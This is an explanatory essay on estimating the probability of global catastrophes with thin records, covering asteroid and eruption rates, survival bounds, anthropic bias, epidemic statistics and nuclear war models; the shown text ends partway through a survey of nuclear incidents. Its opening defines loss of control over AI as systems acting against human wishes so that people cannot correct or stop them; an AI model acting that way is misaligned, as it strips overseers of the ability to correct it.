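# Estimating the risk of human-made catastrophes that have no historical record

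## What makes human-made catastrophes hard to count

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm worldwide. An asteroid impact or a very large volcanic eruption could cause one, and so could people. Human-made risk is the chance of a catastrophe that people cause, on purpose or by accident, including through the machines they build. They might release an engineered pathogen (a virus or bacterium altered to make it more dangerous), fight a nuclear war, or cripple the computer systems that modern economies run on. They might also lose control over AI, meaning that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. No global catastrophe has yet happened in any of these four ways, so anyone estimating the risk has very little to count.

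The risk of an asteroid impact can be estimated by counting. Craters on the Moon and the planets preserve a record of past impacts, and telescopes find the objects that could cause future ones. *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids* (2017) describes how models of asteroid orbits link the two. By 2023 astronomers knew of more than 32,000 near-Earth objects and were finding over 3,000 more each year, according to *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (Grav, Mainzer and Masiero, 2023). For asteroids more than 140 metres across, *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated five million objects, of which three hit the Earth, and calculated a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year. Multiplied by an estimated 22,800 real objects, that makes about 9 in 100,000 a year, or one impact about every 11,000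 years. With so few simulated hits, one fewer or one more would have changed the yearly figure to 6 or 12 in 100,000, but the result broadly agrees with estimates going back to 1958.

Past asteroid impacts can be counted from their craters and approaching asteroids can be catalogued, but there are no comparable records for engineered pandemics. In 2022 the US Congress asked for an assessment of such risks, which the research organisation RAND prepared. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the geological and astronomical record for asteroids with the "little evidence" that exists on pandemics from laboratory accidents or deliberate engineering. It also found little data and little rigorous modelling for AI. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%.

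### Risk, probability and time

The usual definition of risk comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences are if it happens. The answer takes the form of a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

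R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

The consequence is the severity of the event, usually measured in deaths or money. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the same definition to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

People often shorten the definition of risk to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A one-in-a-million chance each year of a billion deaths and a certainty each year of a thousand deaths both come to a thousand expected deaths a year (deaths averaged over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability). Yet hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the full curve, which gives, for every level of harm, the probability of at least that much. To answer the complaint that no list of scenarios is ever complete, they added a last line for "other" scenarios,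 with its own probability. The fact that none of these other scenarios has happened yet is always available as evidence about that probability.

"Probability" can mean frequency, which is how often something happens over many trials, or degree of belief, which is how confident a person is, given what she knows. Kaplan and Garrick calibrated belief against frequency with a lottery basket. If the basket holds 1,000 mixed coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.632 means the confidence a person has that she will draw number 632 or lower. She can use the same scale for a horse race that takes place only once. A worldwide engineered pandemic has no trials to count, so any probability that someone gives for it has to be a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick thought probability was suited to such cases because they saw it as the science of handling a lack of data, whereas statistics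 handles the data that exist. Some people instead conclude that there is too little data to use probability at all.

The two ideas can be combined. An assessor who does not know how often some kind of attack happens can still be 90% confident that the frequency lies between once in 50 years and once in 1,000 years. This range is called a credible interval.

Assessors can update their beliefs about these risks with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new information arrives, but thin evidence changes those beliefs only a little. Suppose an assessor thinks an attack is equally likely to have an annual probability of 1% or 0.1%, and 50 years then pass without one. The chance of 50 years without an attack is 61% if the higher figure is right and 95% if the lower one is, so her confidence in the higher figure falls from 50% to 39%. A colleague who started out 90% sure of the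 higher figure is still 85% sure, so the two remain far apart even though both have reasoned correctly from the same record.

Annual probability, the chance of at least one event of a stated kind in a given year, needs a conversion before anyone can compare it with a figure for a century. If the annual probability is a constant *p* and the years are independent, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one event is therefore

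1 − (1 − p)^T

At 0.3% a year this comes to about 26% over a century. (Simply multiplying by a hundred gives 30%, which is too high because it counts a century with two events twice.)

The yearly probability of a human-made catastrophe, *p*, is unlikely to stay constant. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival still gives the chance of surviving the whole period, but extending a past rate into the future no longer works. If the risk is 0.1% a year for fifty years and then, after some invention, 0.5% a year for the next fifty, the chance of a catastrophe over the century is about 26%. Someone who measured the rate perfectly in the first half and extended it would have estimated 9.5%.

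### Four obstacles

The most severe catastrophes have no past cases, as GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out, and it is easy to read too much into an empty record. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, give the example of an asteroid of a certain size with a true chance of 0.4% a year of striking the Earth. A hundred years of records would most probably contain no strike (the chance of none is 67%), so a simple count would put the rate at zero. Near misses, events that could have become a catastrophe but did not, can fill part of the gap. Astronomers can count the asteroids that passed close by, but it is much harder to judge how close human affairs came to catastrophe.

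**The technology changes.** Old records can overstate or understate the present danger. Beard and colleagues cite a virologist who notes that laboratory safety has generally improved, so past accidents may overstate the current risk, and another researcher who notes that air travel, megacities and factory farms may make pandemics likelier than history suggests. AI poses a harder problem because classical safety analysis, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, depends on listing in advance the ways a system can fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this works for a reactor but not for a general-purpose AI system in open-ended surroundings. The established methods for cyber risk have a similar weakness, because their designers had in mind human attackers with fairly stable characteristics. Touzet and colleagues add that developers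 fit AI models to data instead of designing them part by part, so no blueprint shows how they can fail. There are many tests of what a model can do, but their scores are only inputs to a risk estimate and don't measure how likely a catastrophe is or how many people it would kill.

**Attackers adapt to defences.** Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can look for the weakest target. In 2008 the National Research Council reviewed a computer tool that the US Department of Homeland Security had used to rank the danger from 28 biological agents. The tool relied on experts' estimates of how likely terrorists were to make particular choices. The reviewers called it a "fundamental problem" to treat those choices purely as random events, as one would for natural disasters. They wrote that the probability of an attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input", and advised against using the tool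 until the department had corrected it.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, use a small example to show how the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker can learn. An attacker can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Success kills a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts them to 200,000 either way. A conventional analysis predicts plan B with certainty and puts the whole budget into guarding against it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Guarding only against B now saves 540,000 lives on average, and splitting the budget saves 576,000. The difference in lives is modest, but the probability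 of plan A has risen from zero to 40% solely because of what the attacker could learn.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) had defended the conventional approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, and that terrorism is no different in that respect from a flood or a faulty valve. They are right that an analyst can hold a degree of belief about an attacker. Brown and Cox do not deny this, and they accept that analysts can model what an attacker might find out. They object to leaving that out of the analysis, and the example supports their objection.

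**Nobody could observe human extinction afterwards.** Tegmark and Bostrom point out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that all observers must find that their own species has survived so far, so survival proves little about how dangerous the past was. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to conclude that people tend to underestimate the true risk for this reason. As an invented example, suppose a disaster hits 50 of 100 Earth-like planets and leaves observers alive on only 5 of those 50. Observers then remain on 55 planets, and only 5 of those 55, or 9%, have the disaster in their past, although its real frequency was 50%. This bias matters for existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects) but fades for smaller events, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, because plenty of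 people would survive to record them.

A related problem is that nobody can be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on human extinction by 2100, and for this reason it asks users to answer in good faith.

### What researchers use instead of a count

Several other kinds of evidence bear on these risks. Long natural records, such as the survival of the human species so far, limit how large the natural background risk can be. The record for nuclear war covers only about eight decades and includes no full-scale case. Analysts can extrapolate from the many smaller wars and attacks if they assume that the largest follow the same pattern. The distribution of such events often has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are rare but common enough to account for most of the total harm. Analysts also break an accident or a cyberattack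 into stages and estimate the probability of each. For deliberate attacks, they study past attackers and ask how many people are both willing and able to do great harm. Experiments can measure uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that a tool such as an AI model provides. Analysts can also ask for forecasts from specialists or from superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

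Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims of this general sort, covering 13 kinds of hazard. They graded ten methods on rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles and reports doubt), accessibility (whether a small research group could carry it out) and utility (whether the result helps with policy and communication).

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
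|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams that break a failure into its causes) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities that allow for dependence) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
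| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Opinions weighted by track record or similar | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The grades are informal, and the three authors marked several of the "medium" ones as doubtful. The grades also describe the methods' procedures rather than their accuracy, since no catastrophe has occurred to show which estimates were right. Still, the methods graded best at handling uncertainty are also the hardest to carry out. *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), a later reply by the same authors, accepts this trade-off between rigour and ease.

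Purely analytical arguments got the lowest grades. The most widely discussed is the doomsday argument, which uses no evidence about any particular danger. It treats a living person as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. That person has a 95% chance of not being among the first 5%, so future births are unlikely to exceed nineteen times the births so far. *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) uses a version of this reasoning to derive an annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, which is 18% over a century if it stays constant. An older version, by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, gives humanity less than a 2.5% chance of dying out within 5,100 years. The low grade is justified because the same style of argument produces such different estimates.

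Two estimates of the risk from laboratory escapes differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, even though both were made with the same simple, data-based model. Of the 66 sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to data, models or analytical arguments, and these included every source on AI. Opinion is a legitimate input when degrees of belief are all we have, but Beard and colleagues found that few of the people offering it had stated how uncertain they were, or had done the few hours of training that teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably. They also found researchers repeating weak estimates when better ones existed.

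Willis and colleagues declined to centre their RAND assessment on probabilities. They wrote that they would have low confidence in a probability from any source for very new or poorly understood risks, and that comparing such different dangers by a single number would hide more than it revealed. Beard and colleagues reply, in effect, that governments have to set priorities and trade one risk against another, and cannot do so without some quantities. The RAND assessment partly supports this reply. It reports that the risks from nuclear war and pandemics appear to be rising, which is a judgement about probability, but gives no figure that others could check or dispute.

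Regulators have begun to ask for estimates of AI risk before anyone has agreed how to produce them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the phrase. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on what it means.

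## Natural hazards and what a long record can show

Modern humans have survived at least 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions, ice ages and disease. That record contains no human extinctions to count, but its length still limits how high the natural risk of extinction can be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates this limit by taking all natural causes together and finding which yearly extinction rates would have made it too unlikely for humans to last this long. This approach covers hazards that nobody has thought of, which a sum of the risks from listed hazards might leave out.

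### The survival bound

Suppose natural extinction has the same small chance μ every year. The chance of surviving *t* years, (1 − μ)^t, is then very nearly

e^(−μt)

If natural hazards had a 1 in 87,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be e^(−2.3), or 10%. At 1 in 14,000 per year, it would be e^(−14.3), which is less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude with near certainty that the natural extinction rate is below 1 in 14,000 per year, and with modest confidence that it is below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, these limits are about 0.7% and 0.1%.

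The 10% is the chance of humans surviving if the rate is 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the rate is that high given that they survived. The two are equal only for an assessor who began by treating all rates as equally likely. An assessor who already thought high rates improbable would put the second chance below 10%. The figures are also upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. At 1 in 10 million a year, survival would have been 98% likely, so the record gives no reason to reject such a rate.

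The limit depends on the starting date chosen for the record. Starting with fossils from Morocco that may belong to modern humans, which are about 315,000 years old, tightens the stricter limit from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 23,000. Starting with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, tightens the looser limit from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000. But several species of *Homo* died out in that time, so the figure for the genus applies to the extinction of the whole lineage, which is less likely than the extinction of one species.

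The bound also assumes that natural dangers are no worse now than they were for most of the past. If the rate varied, the same calculation limits its average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that humanity's larger population, wider geographic range and better technology have reduced some natural risks, in which case the bound would still hold. They exclude all risks from human activity.

They then checked the bound against other species. The highest fossil-based estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions are rarer still, with 18 in 541 million years by a generous count. All these figures imply annual rates well below 1 in 87,000, so the bound is plausible and probably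 loose.

### Asteroids and volcanoes

The bound would also fail if some hazard that reliably killed everyone struck more often than once every 14,000 years. Large asteroids strike far less often than that. To work out how often they strike, astronomers first have to estimate how many they have missed. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, started from more than 15,000 near-Earth objects that the Catalina Sky Survey detected between 2013 and 2022. They grouped possible asteroids by orbit and brightness, simulated many in each group, and calculated what share the survey would have detected. Roughly speaking, if the survey would detect one in ten asteroids of some kind and it found 30, about 300 exist.

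A small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one, so brightness alone is not enough to determine size. Nesvorný and colleagues therefore added measurements of how reflective 428 objects are, taken from infrared space telescope observations. They estimate that there are about 830 near-Earth objects more than 1 km across, give or take 60.

Objects of that size hit the Earth about once every 650,000 years, according to *The steady state population of Earth's minimoons of lunar provenance* (2025). The rate it gives for the Moon, based on lunar craters, is about 12 times lower. The Earth's target area is about 13 times larger, so the telescope and crater estimates agree to within the margin of error.

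A telescope survey can also show whether the current danger is above or below the long-run average. No known object has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* notes that this could justify cutting the estimated impact rate for asteroids over 140 metres by 38% to 55%, depending on how many of them astronomers have already found.

Geologists have no such catalogue of future eruptions, so they count old deposits. "Super-eruptions" throw out at least a trillion tons of material, some 2,000 times as much as the Icelandic eruption that closed northern Europe's airspace in 2010. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports an estimate by Rougier and colleagues that the chance of one is 6 in 100,000 a year, or one every 17,000 years. Four eruptions in the last 100,000 years reached that size: Toba in Indonesia,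 Oruanui in New Zealand, Aira in Japan and Atitlán in Guatemala. Counting those four gives one every 25,000 years, but with so few events the true figure could easily lie between 10,000 and 90,000 years.

Beside the newer estimate, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list an older one of one super-eruption every 1.1 million years. At that rate, the chance of four or more in 100,000 years would be about 3 in a million, so the older estimate looks badly wrong. Published rates have differed by a factor of 65 even for this hazard, which has a geological record.

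Super-eruptions happen more often than once in 87,000 years, so if the looser survival limit holds, humans must be able to survive most of them. Extinction would probably take something larger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about every 6 million years. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that geologists link to mass extinctions, happen every 20 to 30 million years.

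### Severe epidemics

Figures for epidemic deaths become more common from the 17th century, when many parts of the world began to keep public records. That period is short by geological standards but contains many more events. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They stopped at 1945 because they wanted to see how diseases behave without vaccines and effective treatments, which ended many later epidemics. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population.

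The intensities have a heavy tail. Among the severe epidemics, the chance that one exceeds intensity *i* falls roughly in proportion to i^(−0.71), so epidemics ten times as intense are only about five times as rare. To get an annual probability, Marani and colleagues combined this curve with the number of new epidemics each year, which varied ninefold over the period. At the rate of 2000 to 2019, they expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza about once every 400 years, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489. At the rate around 1918, they would expect one every 91 years.

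For COVID-19 they give two answers. An epidemic with its actual intensity should recur about every 59 years. They also considered how intense it might have been without lockdowns and other restrictions, and assumed eight times as many deaths, the upper end of what modelling had suggested for some countries. That gives one every 209 years. Their best-known result, a 38% chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19, uses the 209-year figure and a lifetime of 100 years:

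1 − (1 − 1/209)^100 = 0.38

The same formula gives 82% with the 59-year figure. New diseases may also be emerging from animals more often as people change the environment. If the rate tripled, the 38% would become 76%.

A single event can dominate this sort of record. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises another estimate, that outbreaks since 1918 have killed an average of 3.3 million people a year, because including the 1918 influenza raises the average almost tenfold. Marani and colleagues fit a curve to many epidemics, so their estimate depends less on any one of them. The curve held up when they randomly changed every recorded intensity by up to 50%, but that does not test whether it continues beyond the worst epidemics on record, where a threat to the whole species would lie.

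### Whether survivors misread their own past

Because only survivors can look back, the past can seem safer than it was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how far this could distort an estimate. Let *P* be the true probability of a catastrophe in some period, and *Q* the probability that humans survive it. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

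PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In the earlier example of 100 planets, P was 50% and Q was 10%, which gives the 9% found there. Observers who relied on their own record would therefore understate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, because nobody can have an unsurvivable event in their past, however common such events are. For example, nobody will ever find the crater of a 100-km object that struck within the last million years, because nobody would have survived the impact.

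The bias affects estimates that rely on the Earth's own history. It has little effect on telescope counts of asteroids or of exploding stars in other galaxies. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* avoids the bias for cosmic disasters that would sterilise whole planets. If these were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later planets would seldom last long enough to produce observers. Because the Earth formed rather late, Tegmark and Bostrom infer that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years.

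Volcanoes have no outside record of this kind, so the bias could matter more for them. Ćirković and colleagues mention that the Toba eruption, about 74,000 years ago, may have left only about 1,000 people alive. Later evidence makes this less likely. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most species of great ape show no population crash at the time. If humans had a 90% chance of surviving an eruption like Toba, and P is again 50%, the formula gives an error of only 6%.

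The survival bound seems more exposed to survivorship bias, since survival is the only evidence it uses. If a species always needed 200,000 years to develop science, every scientific species would have survived at least that long, no matter how dangerous its planet was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the time needed was probably a matter of chance. Suppose that science takes an average of a million years to appear and that extinction strikes every thousand years on average. The few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast, typically after about a thousand years. A long past is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. In their simplest model, even the largest possible bias raises the limits only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 and from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

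The bias becomes severe only if science was very unlikely to appear early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also built models with this feature, in which observers in a dangerous world would still typically belong to a species about 200,000 years old. In these models, the chance of science appearing within the first 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion, which the researchers consider absurdly confident. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. This is suggestive, but art is very different from science. One of the models also gives a 1% chance of science within 100,000 years, which does not look absurd. The comparison with other mammals is better support, because their extinctions had little to do with whether humans would be around to count them.

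*How to Select Observers* (2020) raises a more basic doubt about when the effect arises. On this account, it tends to arise when an outside procedure picks a person from a group, and tends not to when an observer simply finds herself to be a member. For the survival bound, the question is whether a person may count her own existence as evidence. If she may, worlds where humans rarely die out become more credible because they contain more observers, and the formula e^(−μt) needs no correction. If she has to take her existence as given, the formula needs a correction whose size depends on how early science could have appeared.

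### Civilisation is younger than the species

Baum accepts that 200,000 years of human survival make an unsurvivable natural hazard unlikely, but objects to using this record to dismiss natural risks in general. Natural events could cause societal breakdown (the loss of the institutions and supply systems that a modern society depends on) without causing extinction. Civilisation of any kind is only about 10,000 years old, so most of this record predates it. Early humans could have lived through many asteroid impacts or eruptions that would be disastrous for a society that relies on trade and electricity.

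Solar storms are Baum's clearest case. For nearly all of human history, even strong solar storms did practically no harm, so people had no reason to notice them. In 1859 one disrupted telegraph systems, and estimates of how often a storm that strong occurs range from once in 100 years to once in 500. There is evidence of stronger storms in 660 BCE, 775 and 994. A storm the size of the 1859 one could now damage power grids and satellites, and some studies put the cost in the trillions of dollars. Natural events could also set off human-made disasters. During a solar storm in 1967, US forces suspected the Soviet Union was jamming their radar ahead of an attack.

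Baum does not estimate the probability of a breakdown from any of these causes, and says that nobody has studied how large an eruption would have to be to cause one. The objection does not weaken the bound on extinction, but it shows that a low extinction rate does not imply a low rate of global catastrophe.

The bound is harder to apply to pandemics, even for extinction risk. Manheim argued in 2018 that the historical record leaves the natural pandemic risk much more uncertain than earlier analyses had assumed, both because the surviving evidence is a biased sample and because the risk has changed. As Baum summarises the argument, a lethal disease in early prehistory might have wiped out one isolated group and left no archaeological trace, but the same disease could now spread around the world. People also now have more contact with wild animals, and factory farms give diseases new chances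 to cross into humans, although modern medicine reduces the risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow for this possibility and calculate how large the change would have to be. For natural disease to carry a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 under their most cautious limit on that risk, and by at least 870 under their tightest. The change from scattered bands to a world connected by air travel might have raised the risk 14-fold. But *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

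### Why the bound does not cover new technologies

No one had nuclear weapons before 1945, so the previous 200,000 years provide no evidence about how safely people can live with them. The formula can still be applied to the years since, but such a short record gives only a very weak upper limit on the risk. The table shows how high the annual probability would have to be for a record of each length to have a 10% chance of being empty, and how high for a one-in-a-million chance.

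| Record with no event | Years | 10% chance of an empty record | One-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Modern humans | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Civilisation of any kind | 10,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 720 |
| A technology as old as nuclear weapons | 80 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 6 |
| A technology ten years old | 10 | 1 in 5 | 3 in 4 |

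An annual probability of 1 in 35 would make a catastrophe about 94% likely within a century, yet 80 years without one would not rule out that probability. The last two rows also assume a constant risk, which is hard to defend for a technology that changes from decade to decade.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless think that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit that this relies far more on speculation. Ord later took the comparison further. For example, they use President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural causes. However, this calculation depends on one participant's opinion about the chance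 of war and a supposed chance that war would cause extinction.

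## Nuclear war: a short record with no events

Nuclear war has the longest record of the four human-made dangers. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon against an enemy in the 81 years since.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, define nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons. By that definition the Second World War was a nuclear war, and in 2018 the simple frequency was one in 72 years. They consider this a poor guide to the future because the United States invented the weapon during that war, which cannot happen again, and Japan could not retaliate in kind. Counting only the years since the second bomb avoids this problem but leaves no events from which to calculate a frequency.

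### Three estimates from zero events

A simple count would put the annual probability *p* at zero. The test used for natural extinction, which asks how high a rate could be before a quiet record became surprising, works here too. The chance of 81 quiet years falls to 5% when *p* is 3.6%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of years:

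3/81 = 3.7% a year

This is a 95% upper limit, not a best estimate. A best estimate needs a prior, meaning a starting belief about *p* that Bayes' theorem can then update. Laplace's rule starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *k* events in *n* years, the expected annual probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is here

1/83 = 1.2% a year

The Jeffreys prior puts more of the starting belief near 0 and near 1. Its formula is (k + ½)/(n + 1), which gives

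0.5/82 = 0.6% a year

Both formulas in effect add imaginary years to the record. Laplace's rule adds one year with a nuclear war and one without, and the Jeffreys prior adds half a year of each. Because the record contains no nuclear wars, the top of each fraction comes entirely from the imaginary years, so Laplace's estimate is twice the Jeffreys estimate. Adding a tenth of a year of each would give 0.12%, and the record would support that figure just as well. Both standard priors also imply that, before any evidence, the chance of nuclear war in a given year is 50%.

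The 81 years do rule out very high rates, as the next table shows.

| Annual probability | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The record barely helps distinguish between annual probabilities below about 1%. Someone who initially thought 0.1% and 0.01% were equally likely would now be 48% confident in the higher figure.

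Putting Laplace's 1.2% into the formula for a century gives a 70% chance of nuclear war, but that treats 1.2% as the known rate. Averaging over the possible values of *p* instead gives an 82/(82 + *m*) chance of avoiding nuclear war for the next *m* years. For a century this is 45%, so the chance of war is 55%. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of war is 33%.

None of these methods accounts for severity. The use of a single weapon, a war that kills ten million people and a war that kills everybody cannot all be equally likely, but Laplace's rule gives 1 in 83 for each because none has happened since 1945.

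### Hellman's four steps

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. If the coin is heavily weighted toward tails, a long run of tails shows little about the chance of heads. But a toss that teeters on its edge before landing tails, like a year in which war nearly starts, is also evidence about that chance.

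Hellman's example is the Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. That month, a tire burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde tires had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the Concorde failures had pierced a fuel tank, so an analyst could have seen the danger before any fatal crash.

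Hellman, a professor at Stanford University, applied the same idea to nuclear war in 2008. A later course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), explains the calculation. The calculation covers only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba like the one in 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles on the island.

| Step | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
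| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 3 cases in 50 years | 6% a year |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1 of the 3 cases | 1 in 3 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | Opinions of people involved in 1962 | 10% to 50% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | Hellman's judgement | 10% to 50% |

The three cases were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Hellman compared this to living beside 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure a year. He called the estimate a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to nuclear war.

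Together, the first two steps amount to only one observation, a single crisis in 50 years. Hellman found three cases in that period, one of which became a crisis. If he had found ten cases and still only one crisis, the rate would have been the same. A single crisis is also a weak basis for a rate, since a standard 95% interval runs from about one every 2,000 years to one every 9 years. Baum and colleagues similarly say that Hellman should have given ranges for these steps as well.

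Most of the argument is about the third step. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman set aside Bundy's and Dillon's views because neither man knew that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons they could have used against an American invasion, or that Soviet submarines near the island carried nuclear torpedoes.

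That is a good reason to doubt Bundy's figure, but it doesn't show that the chance was at least 10%. Using Bundy's 1% would lower the bottom of the final range from 0.02% to 0.002%. Hellman also chose the range for the last step partly to avoid seeming alarmist, which Beard and colleagues criticise as openly cherry-picking evidence. In the later chapter, Hellman says he would now aim for accuracy instead of caution.

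The chapter also gives a simpler estimate of about 1% a year, by which Hellman means between 0.3% and 3%. He argues that 10% is too high because deterrence has lasted for decades. He considers 0.1% too low because, at the present rate, there would be about 15 crises like that of 1962 in a thousand years, and at least one would probably end in war. If each crisis carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one war would be 79%. At Bundy's 1% it would be 14%, so this argument also depends on the disputed risk that a crisis ends in war.

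Such crises alone can also hardly account for a risk of 1% a year. If one occurs every 66 years, two in three would have to end in nuclear war, which is more than even Kennedy's higher figure. The rest of the risk would have to come from other causes. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), Hellman reports informally polling about 1,000 people, most of whom agreed that 10% seems too high and 0.1% too low. The poll shows that many people find the estimate plausible, but they had no better record to consult than Hellman did.

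### Other routes to nuclear war

Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route. Their model has two main branches. In one, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack and strikes first anyway. In the other, it wrongly believes that an attack has begun and launches what it thinks is retaliation. The yearly rate of nuclear war is then

λ = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

Here λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and P_T is the chance that such a threat provokes one. λ_F and P_F are the corresponding rate and chance for false beliefs that an attack is under way.

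The deliberate branch contains six scenarios. Each starts with a proxy war, a crisis without fighting or a war in which a nuclear-armed state fights directly, and then escalates either on purpose or by accident. The mistaken branch contains eight scenarios. Four begin with a real nuclear explosion that was not an act of war, such as a terrorist bomb or an accident with a country's own weapon. The other four are false alarms caused by military exercises, human error, faulty equipment or harmless events such as the launch of a research rocket.

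They then collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and matched them to the scenarios. In 1969, for example, China and the Soviet Union fought over their border and exchanged nuclear threats, and Soviet diplomats probed how the United States would react to a nuclear strike. In 1979, an American technician loaded a training tape of a simulated attack into a warning computer that was in live use.

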